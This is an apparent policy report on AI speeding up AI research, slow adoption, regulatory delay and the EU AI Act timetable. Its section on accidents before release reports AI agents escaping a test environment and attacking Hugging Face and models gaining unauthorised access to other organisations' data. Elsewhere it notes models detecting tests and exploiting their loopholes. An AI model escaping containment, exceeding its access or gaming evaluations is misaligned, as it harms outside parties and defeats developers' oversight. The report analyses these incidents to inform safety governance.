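In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample and how the company framed the questions.

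Estimates from elsewhere are much lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI speeds up coding about 2 times and treats 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible value. That lower figure comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought those results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

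Large gains for individual workers and a much smaller gain for the company can both be real. By the bottleneck formula, making about 55% of the cycle twelve times as fast would make the whole cycle twice as fast.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was therefore at most 1% at the start of that period. The figure measures how much more OpenAI uses AI labour, but not how much research it gets in return. The company's stated goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

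Anthropic has set itself a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress," which Cotra describes as having two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in a filing before its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

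METR's figures are inconclusive. The overall pace has roughly doubled, but if AI raised it from 1.2 to 2, AI multiplied it by only about 1.7. That is enough if AI must account for most of the doubling, but not if it must account for all of it.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just under 2 in the private version, said it was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),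 METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve at more than double their old rate to double the overall pace. That means three times as fast if algorithms used to supply half of the growth, and two and a half times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

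Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With the same chips, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

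The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption, which implies that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Under the bottleneck formula, if labour accounts for half of the research cycle, no amount of extra labour could double the rate of discovery. Cunningham and colleagues say it is not obvious which formula is right. The match with the staff polls adds little support, because METR considers those polls weak.

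Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. As an illustration, suppose the pace doubles each time Anthropic makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. At today's doubled pace, the next such stretch would take a year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three months. If this pattern continued, the pace would become infinite within two years.

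A doubling of the pace does not show that the acceleration will compound in this way. In the feedback condition, r × e × c is the fraction of each improvement that comes back through the loop. If we call this fraction L, an initial improvement of 1% leads to a further L%, then L²%, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − L)% if L is below 1. If human effort and experimental computing grow steadily and training compute stays fixed, the loop multiplies the long-run rate of progress by 1/(1 − L). With L at one half, the pace doubles and stays there. METR's finding is consistent with a loop of that strength and with a stronger one that is still speeding up. To tell them apart, METR would need to see whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve.

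METR's result still surprised many people who follow the subject. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. These low forecasts are a reason to distrust confident predictions that the loop will stay weak, though they don't show that the naive extrapolation is right.

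### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that people who fear recursive self-improvement often confuse two kinds of recursion, which he calls "weak" and "strong" in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology helps to produce more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion requires a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, and he believes no technology has ever done this.

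METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, following objectives set by managers. If he is right, METR has good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. METR's own account is largely consistent with his view. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

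Ball also objects that training compute is not the only kind that matters. Companies have greatly increased inference compute, the computing power they use to run finished models, and AI agents depend on it to write code and analyse experiments. This does not contradict METR, since a company that uses more AI labour has to use more inference compute, but it affects how long the acceleration can last. If Anthropic doubled its pace by running many more agents, it would have to keep increasing its spending to accelerate further, and no company can keep repeating OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months.

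Other sceptics include David Holtz of OpenAI and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind. According to Ball, they and others objected that the redactions leave the findings without enough empirical support, and that spending on computing is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. The sceptics he names work for Anthropic's competitors, and Cotra, Kwa and Cunningham all work at METR, so few people in the debate are independent of both METR and Anthropic's competitors.

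Ball's distinction is about who controls the research, whereas the feedback condition is about how fast it goes. Acceleration could sustain itself while people still chose every task, if AI helped them enough. A company could also hand over all its research to AI and see progress slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI improved. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far, and could make the best systems considerably more dangerous.

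He supports laws that keep people in control of AI development and require outside evaluators inside the largest companies. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies also rely on AI for safety work, such as monitoring agents and finding security flaws.

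## Which effects wait for adoption and which do not

Even if AI companies improve their models twice as fast, hospitals and law firms may not change how they work any sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly researchers invent new methods. They also believe AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment rather than development. If they are right about both, regulators have far more time than the pace of model releases suggests.

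### Why new methods take so long to reach working life

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies the distinction to law. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

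Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most of these tools rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

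Learning from experience also takes longer outside a computer. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which supplied better data. That took over two decades because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of testing. Offices have a milder version of the problem, because employees have never written down much of what they know about their work.

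### Electricity in the factory

The essay's main historical example comes from the economist Paul David, who looked to electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why productivity in the West was growing slowly despite a wave of innovation in microelectronics. By 1900, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

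Factories that bought electric motors often gained little at first. Water or steam had driven their machines through long rotating shafts, and many owners installed a motor to turn each section of shafting but left the rest of the plant unchanged. The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings that didn't have to support heavy shafts, and stop one department without shutting down the whole plant.

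*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and so rose more than it had in the previous three decades. Over the same ten years, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

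Reorganisation was only one cause of the delay. Many owners kept their old plants because the plants still worked and replacing them was not profitable. Electricity became much cheaper from about 1914, and industrial wages rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to the combination of new technology and a changed labour market.

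Some of these obstacles are smaller for AI, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without replacing a usable building. But it may still need new skills, forms of organisation and legal rules. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists all of these among the changes that a technology of this kind requires, and writes that they typically take "decades, rather than years". Electrification is good evidence that AI's economic effects will lag behind its capabilities, but weaker evidence of a forty-year lag.

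### More code, few more products

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. If AI were about to remove the usual delay between a new method and its results, the change would show up in finished software before most other places.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers who don't seem to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that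 work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of output before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

The economists think the gains shrink because people still have to review the changes and manage the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. As an illustration, suppose a stage of production combines code, X, with human effort, H, to give output

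Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

A count of releases is an imperfect measure of what users get, since one release can contain far more improvements than another. The estimate also leaves out developers who had released nothing in the eleven weeks before they adopted the tools, so it misses people whose first product AI made possible. Such products show up in the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The economists can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't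 found them yet.

Neither comparison covers software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also reports more public coding activity, but states that its measures do not show how much more usable software people produced. The gap between code and products may also narrow as models improve. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in late 2025, near the end of the period the study covers.

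### Harms that grow with use

These delays apply to the benefits of AI but only to some of its harms. A biased hiring model harms applicants only once an employer uses it, and it harms more people as it handles more applications. Job losses across the economy likewise require many firms to reorganise work around AI. A rule on either harm can arrive a few years late and still prevent most of it.

But AI can affect many people even when few organizations have adopted it. One benefits agency could expose every claimant in a country to the same error. One city government, New York's, launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, a case Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a warning against moving too fast. They also acknowledge that copywriters and translators have already suffered substantial job losses, even though most workers use AI only lightly.

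Regulators can lose much of the time they have to respond before they notice a problem. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while workers still pick and pack them. Employment statistics show that the workers still have jobs, but generally not that their tasks or pace of work have changed.

Social media gives some reason to doubt that slow adoption will protect the public. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the algorithms that select what people see in their feeds as a kind of AI, and say regulators were slow to act on them. Investigators can often trace the harm from a car crash to a faulty product, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds have done. Slow adoption gives regulators more time, but that time is of little use without reliable evidence of the effects.

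### Misuse by a few skilled people

A criminal with access to a capable model and the skill to use it may be able to break into a computer network without waiting for employers to reorganise their work. Criminals also avoid some of the bottlenecks that slow software companies, since they don't need to win customers and can often tolerate many failed attempts.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI but doubt that developers can prevent it by training models to refuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender plans a marketing campaign or a fraud. They would rely mainly on defences where the attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser protections and staff training. They would also screen purchases of the materials and equipment needed to make biological weapons. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used, so regulators would not need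 to revise them for every release.

Organisations must adopt the defences too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations are slow to change the way they work, many will also be slow to improve their security. An attacker can use a new model the day it becomes available, while a hospital may have to test an update, train its staff and replace old equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Google, for example, has used language models to find security problems in open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI. This could work well for large technology companies, but finding a flaw takes less time than repairing every copy of the software that contains it. Slow adoption gives society more time to prepare for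 job losses, but leaves it more exposed to attackers who adopt AI quickly.

### Accidents before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). The attack happened during a test, so it did not depend on any customer using the agents. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) compares what happened to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, sees a "huge blind spot in AI policy".

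More than a year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had given developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives fail. They treat an AI agent escaping and copying itself as a form of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because they expect organisations to require a system to work reliably on less important tasks before trusting it with consequential decisions.

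The Hugging Face attack, though not the kind of catastrophe they had in mind, happened during an evaluation, when a developer is still finding out what a system will do. Requiring systems to pass tests before anyone relies on them offers little protection if the test itself can harm outsiders.

Other details of the incident support Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists conventional security measures, including new credentials, stricter controls on its computing clusters and alerts that reach a responder within minutes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The US government had required the American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. Narayanan and Kapoor had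 warned that such restrictions would deprive defenders of useful tools.

They favour giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. These controls would also suit a laboratory. If a test counts as a small deployment, their claim that the risks come from deployment could still hold, but deployment would then begin before release, and slow adoption by customers would give regulators no extra time.

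Market incentives are also weaker when the victim is outside the company. Hugging Face had to clean up its systems after a test that another company chose to run. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that firms in many industries have neglected safety when the harm fell on others, and that regulation stopped this by making the firms pay for it. They generally prefer rules on the use of AI to rules on its development, but their reasoning also supports rules on dangerous tests.

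### Several deadlines

A regulator therefore has a different deadline for each kind of harm, depending on what has to happen before the harm can occur.

| Harm | What must happen first | Interval that sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job losses or biased decisions | Organisations build AI into routine work | From a usable product to its diffusion |
| Misuse by a few skilled people | They gain access to a sufficiently capable model | From today's capability to public access at the dangerous level |
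| Accident inside a laboratory | The developer runs a sufficiently capable model | From today's capability to the dangerous level inside the company |

Suppose a new rule takes eighteen months to come into force. Daily use of generative AI at work has grown slowly in the United States, so a labour regulator might find most workplaces little changed by then. If AI's time horizon doubles every 129 days, as METR's corrected figures suggest, it grows about 19-fold in that time. A rule on laboratory tests could then apply to models far more capable than the ones regulators studied when they wrote it.

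A developer can gain time to guard against misuse by holding back a model or restricting who may use it, but only until a competitor releases a similar model or someone steals the original. Holding back a release does not delay accidents in the laboratory. To prevent those, the developer needs adequate safeguards before it first runs the model, and a regulator cannot predict that date from adoption surveys.

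## Why rules take years, and when they have not

To have safeguards in place before a developer first runs a dangerous model, a regulator has to act before anyone has seen the model do harm. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still change its course cheaply but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

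Leaded petrol, for example, first went on sale in the United States in 1923. Within two years some public-health experts were objecting, but they couldn't prove that exhaust fumes were harming the public. By the 1970s the evidence was much stronger, but refineries and carmakers had relied on lead for decades. The US government ordered the first cuts in 1973 and didn't finish removing lead from petrol for cars until 1996.

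### Late evidence and slow institutions

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if parliaments could legislate overnight, but their slowness makes it worse, as Carvão, Adler and colleagues note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). The best-known account of this pacing problem is a 2011 book by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his colleagues, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. They argued that technology was accelerating while many laws assumed it would stand still. They also claimed that legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower to adjust, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

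For AI, the shortage of evidence is severe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns, as the United Nations panel does, that governments may get conclusive evidence too late to prevent harm. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, for example, but there is little systematic data on how often they do so or how much damage they cause. Tests before release have also become less informative, because models more often detect that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests.

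In 2025 several companies added safeguards to their new models before releasing them because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A legislature can also act without proof of harm, but it has to justify the burden its rules would place on people and firms.

### What each step is for

In the United States, a congressional committee usually holds hearings on a bill and amends it. Both chambers then have to pass the same text, and the president normally signs it. Hearings let people who would be affected point out mistakes, and the second chamber makes it harder for a narrow majority to push a law through. The only deadline is the end of the two-year term, when bills that haven't passed lapse.

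Congress can go through these steps quickly. The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many members had little time to read it. Arguments over those powers continued for years, and in 2015 Congress stopped an intelligence agency from using one of them to collect phone records in bulk.

European Union laws generally need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took four years and three months from proposal to adoption, and organisations then had two years to prepare.

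Legislators often leave the details of a law to an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) cites a study of 90 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On average, the agency spent four years preparing a proposal and another year and a half turning it into a final rule.

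| Step | Purpose | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | Establish whether a rule is needed and write one that can survive in court | 4 years on average in the EPA study |
| White House review, for significant rules | Check the costs and any conflict with other agencies | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Public comment | Let outsiders correct errors and object | Usually 30 to 60 days |
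| Replies and final text | Show that the agency considered the objections | Most of the remaining 1½ years in the EPA study |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | Give people time to comply | Usually at least 30 days, or 60 for major rules |
| Court challenge, if anyone sues | Stop an agency from exceeding its powers or ignoring evidence | Often a year or more |

White House review can run past its time limit. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* mentions a worker-safety rule that spent three years under review, although it argues that such cases are poor evidence about the whole system.

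Pierce blames the courts for the long drafting stage. Judges have struck down rules because the proposal did not foreshadow the final version or left out a study the agency relied on. An agency therefore has to almost finish its rule before showing it to the public.

In return for the delay, the public gets a fuller explanation of an agency's decisions, including why it rejected some people's arguments. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), the law professor Jason Webb Yackee and the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee counted the words in the National Park Service's rules. The average final rule grew from 849 words in the years up to 1975 to 4,014 words between 1976 and 1990. In a 1959 park rule, the agency stated only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without naming any. A 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, came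 with nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering the public's comments.

### Four cases

Governments have taken anywhere from weeks to decades to regulate a new technology. For each case, the table shows how long regulation took, counted both from an early practical use and from the event that prompted action.

| Technology | Starting point | Rule | Time from starting point | Time from the prompt |
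|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Ford Model T, October 1908 | US vehicle safety act, September 1966 | 58 years | 9 months after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* |
| Aviation | First scheduled passenger airline, January 1914 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 12 years | 8 months after the navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed |
| Recombinant DNA | First gene transfers into bacteria, 1973 | US research guidelines, June 1976 | 3 years | 23 months after leading scientists called for a pause |
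| Covid-19 vaccine (Pfizer-BioNTech) | First doses in a trial, April 2020 | US emergency authorisation, December 2020 | 8 months | 3 weeks after the application |

By 1966 about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. States had regulated drivers since Connecticut set a speed limit in 1901, but Congress had left car design largely to manufacturers. After Nader's book made car design a national issue, Congress passed a safety law in less than a year. Similarly, in aviation, the *Shenandoah* disaster set off a public row about the state of American flying, a presidential board recommended federal regulation, and Congress agreed within months. The industry wanted the law too, because passengers were afraid to fly.

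These cases suggest that most of the delay comes before lawmakers seriously try to pass a rule, but they include only attempts that succeeded. In 2018, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Bills for a general US privacy law stalled in 2022 and 2024 without reaching a floor vote in either chamber.

Researchers themselves warned about the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss safeguards, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines sixteen months later. The NIH didn't need a statute because it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its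 grants. Privately funded companies were free to ignore the guidelines, though many followed them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could authorise a Covid vaccine quickly because Congress had given it the power in 2004 to allow unapproved products in an emergency. The manufacturers had also finished most of the work before they applied. They had tested the vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people, and the FDA had told them in advance how long to follow the participants. The FDA did not fully approve the vaccine until August 2021.

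### Whether American rulemaking has slowed down

Many American legal scholars believe rulemaking has "ossified" since the 1970s, as courts, presidents and Congress added more procedures. The Yackees tested this by matching 2,718 final rules from the Department of the Interior with the proposals that led to them. The department covers parks, wildlife, public land and Native American affairs.

| Department of the Interior | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
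|---|---|---|
| Final within about 200 days | 80% | 40% |
| Final within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |

The first two rows leave out proposals that never became rules. The department slowed, but it still finished about 90% of the later rules within two years, and fewer than 1% of all the rules took five years or more. It also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period than between 1955 and 1975. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem is weak.

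Pierce objects that they studied the wrong rules. He thinks the problem affects only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects, and that a sample full of routine rules would hide it. The Interior data offer some support. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all of its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules, which involve more politics and science.

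He also objects that the Yackees measured from the proposal and so left out the drafting stage. He assumes that the Interior Department's time was divided before and after the proposal in the same proportions as the EPA's, and infers that most of its rules took six to eight years. That estimate is too high, because 90% of the later rules were final within two years of being proposed, and nearly two-thirds were final within one. By the same proportions, a rule that became final a year after its proposal would have taken less than four years in all.

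Other studies have not found a general slowdown. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedures might speed rules up, although the effect could fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and the time a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and also found evidence that agencies issue plenty of rules.

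None of this settles the dispute over high-stakes rules. Pierce acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of them, and that most of the evidence for his view covered only one or a few rules at a time.

Court review can also protect a rule. US regulators began work on requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in 1969, but the Reagan administration cancelled the requirement in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified the cancellation. Pierce criticises that decision for encouraging judges to demand long explanations, but here the demand helped save a safety measure. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars in 1997, 28 years after work began, and much of that delay came from disagreement about whether to have the rule at all.

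### New technology under old law

A government may not need a new rule for a new technology. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007) that the legal problems new technology creates are "relatively rare and quite specific". Traffic rules, for example, apply to cars with electric windows without any need for clarification. When a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email could be a signature, it relied on earlier cases about telegrams.

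She identifies four situations in which the law may need to change:

- A new activity needs rules of its own. Railways, for instance, brought new physical dangers.
- Nobody knows how existing law applies. Lawyers were unsure whether to treat an embryo created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as a person, as property or as something else.
- An old rule covers too much or too little. At least one court had held that a woman committed adultery by conceiving with donated sperm.
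- The reason for a rule has disappeared.

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses criticises the image of a race between law and technology because it treats each as a single thing with measurable progress. A better question is which of the four problems a particular invention raises, and whether a court, agency or legislature should deal with it.

Marchant's favourite example, nanotechnology, looks weaker in this light. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he writes that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology, fifteen years after people were demanding binding rules. But the EPA already had powers over new chemicals under a 1976 statute, which it used in 2017 to require reports from makers of nanoscale materials.

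Regulators have also at times applied existing law to AI quickly. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks while it made changes.

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further than Bennett Moses and argues that the general law of fraud, contract and injury can handle nearly all new technology. The history of the car only partly supports him. In 1916, New York's highest court allowed a man to sue Buick over a defective wheel. Earlier law would probably not have permitted this, because he had bought the car from a dealer. Carmakers therefore faced claims for dangerous defects only eight years after the Model T appeared. But seat belts did not become compulsory in new American cars until federal standards took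 effect in 1968. Lawsuits work best when someone can trace an injury to a particular fault, and they usually come after the injury.

### Delay as a political choice

Legislators may also leave a technology alone by choice. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer writes that members of Congress often pass hard questions to agencies, then blame the agencies when things go wrong, and that technology bills tend to be a low priority for them. One exception was a 2021 law against telecommunications equipment from companies the government regards as a security threat. The law was narrow, faced little opposition in Congress, and let members look tough on China.

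In coal mining, the same institutions worked much faster once politicians wanted a result. In 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Congress passed a mine safety law the next year. The Bureau of Mines, which had typically proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 44 in the following three years. More generally, Yackee and Yackee found that the Interior Department's agencies tended to write more rules when Congress paid them more attention.

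Thierer also thinks Congress has too few staff and too little expertise, so he doesn't attribute all the delay to choice. Political will matters most when a remedy already exists. Engineers knew a good deal about preventing mine explosions by 1968, and some cars had seat belts long before the government required them. Lawmakers who want to stop an AI agent from escaping during a test don't yet have a proven design to require by law.

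### What remains of the pacing problem

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned European specialists in mid-2024 using a Policy Delphi, a survey run over several rounds to bring out experts' disagreements. Of the 22 people who answered in the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation, and the rest were neutral.

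The panel was small, although the organisers had invited 203 people. Only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry. The result therefore reflects the beliefs of some European policy specialists and is not a reliable forecast.

Their comments were more divided than the vote. One respondent said democratic decisions are slow because all parts of society need to be consulted. Another disagreed that regulation always lags, and argued that its purpose is to set values that new technologies have to comply with. One expert noted that the EU's AI Act had taken several years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed.

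In the second round, the experts rated enforcement resources as the most important factor in keeping EU regulation up to date, ahead of technology-neutral definitions and trial schemes for new products. If they are right, governments could respond much sooner by hiring more inspectors and technical staff, without passing laws any faster.

The evidence doesn't support the broadest version of the pacing problem. Most new products raise no new legal question, and routine American rules usually become final within a year or two of being proposed. Marchant's claim that institutions are getting slower fits the Interior Department after 1975, but later studies found no general breakdown.

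The problem is real for high-stakes rules on conduct that existing law doesn't cover. The procedure for making these rules makes it harder to respond to rapid change. If a US agency learns of an important development after publishing its proposal, it can't simply rewrite the rule, because a court may decide that the public never had a chance to comment on the new version.

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by creating emergency powers in advance, as Congress did sixteen years before the FDA authorised a Covid vaccine. But the FDA also had decades of experience with vaccine trials and knew what evidence to demand. An AI regulator with the same legal power would still need tests it could trust.

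## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The European Union has given regulators legal powers over AI, but most of the technical standards they need are unfinished. Its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and relies largely on technical standards to define what that means in practice. The standards were due in April 2025. By December 2026 only one had full legal effect, and the EU had postponed the rules that depend on them.

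### The Act's timetable

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by its use. It banned a few practices, set demanding requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and left most other software alone. As Emborg noted in Verfassungsblog, the draft did not define general-purpose AI and addressed only systems for specific purposes. ChatGPT did not fit that scheme because people could use it for almost anything.

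Lawmakers were still amending the draft when ChatGPT came out. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the makers of foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on these models that autumn, and the dispute lasted into the final weeks of negotiation. The agreement of December 2023 included a chapter on general-purpose models.

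The table gives the leading model at each step. For the first two rows, this is OpenAI's best public language model. From GPT-4 onwards, it is the model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Date | Step | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes to add duties for makers of foundation models | GPT-4 |
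| December 2023 | Political agreement | GPT-4 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | o1 |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models | o3-pro |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply | o3-pro |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus, which amends the Act | Gemini 3 Pro |
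| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force | Claude Fable 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties on model providers | Claude Fable 5 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | – |
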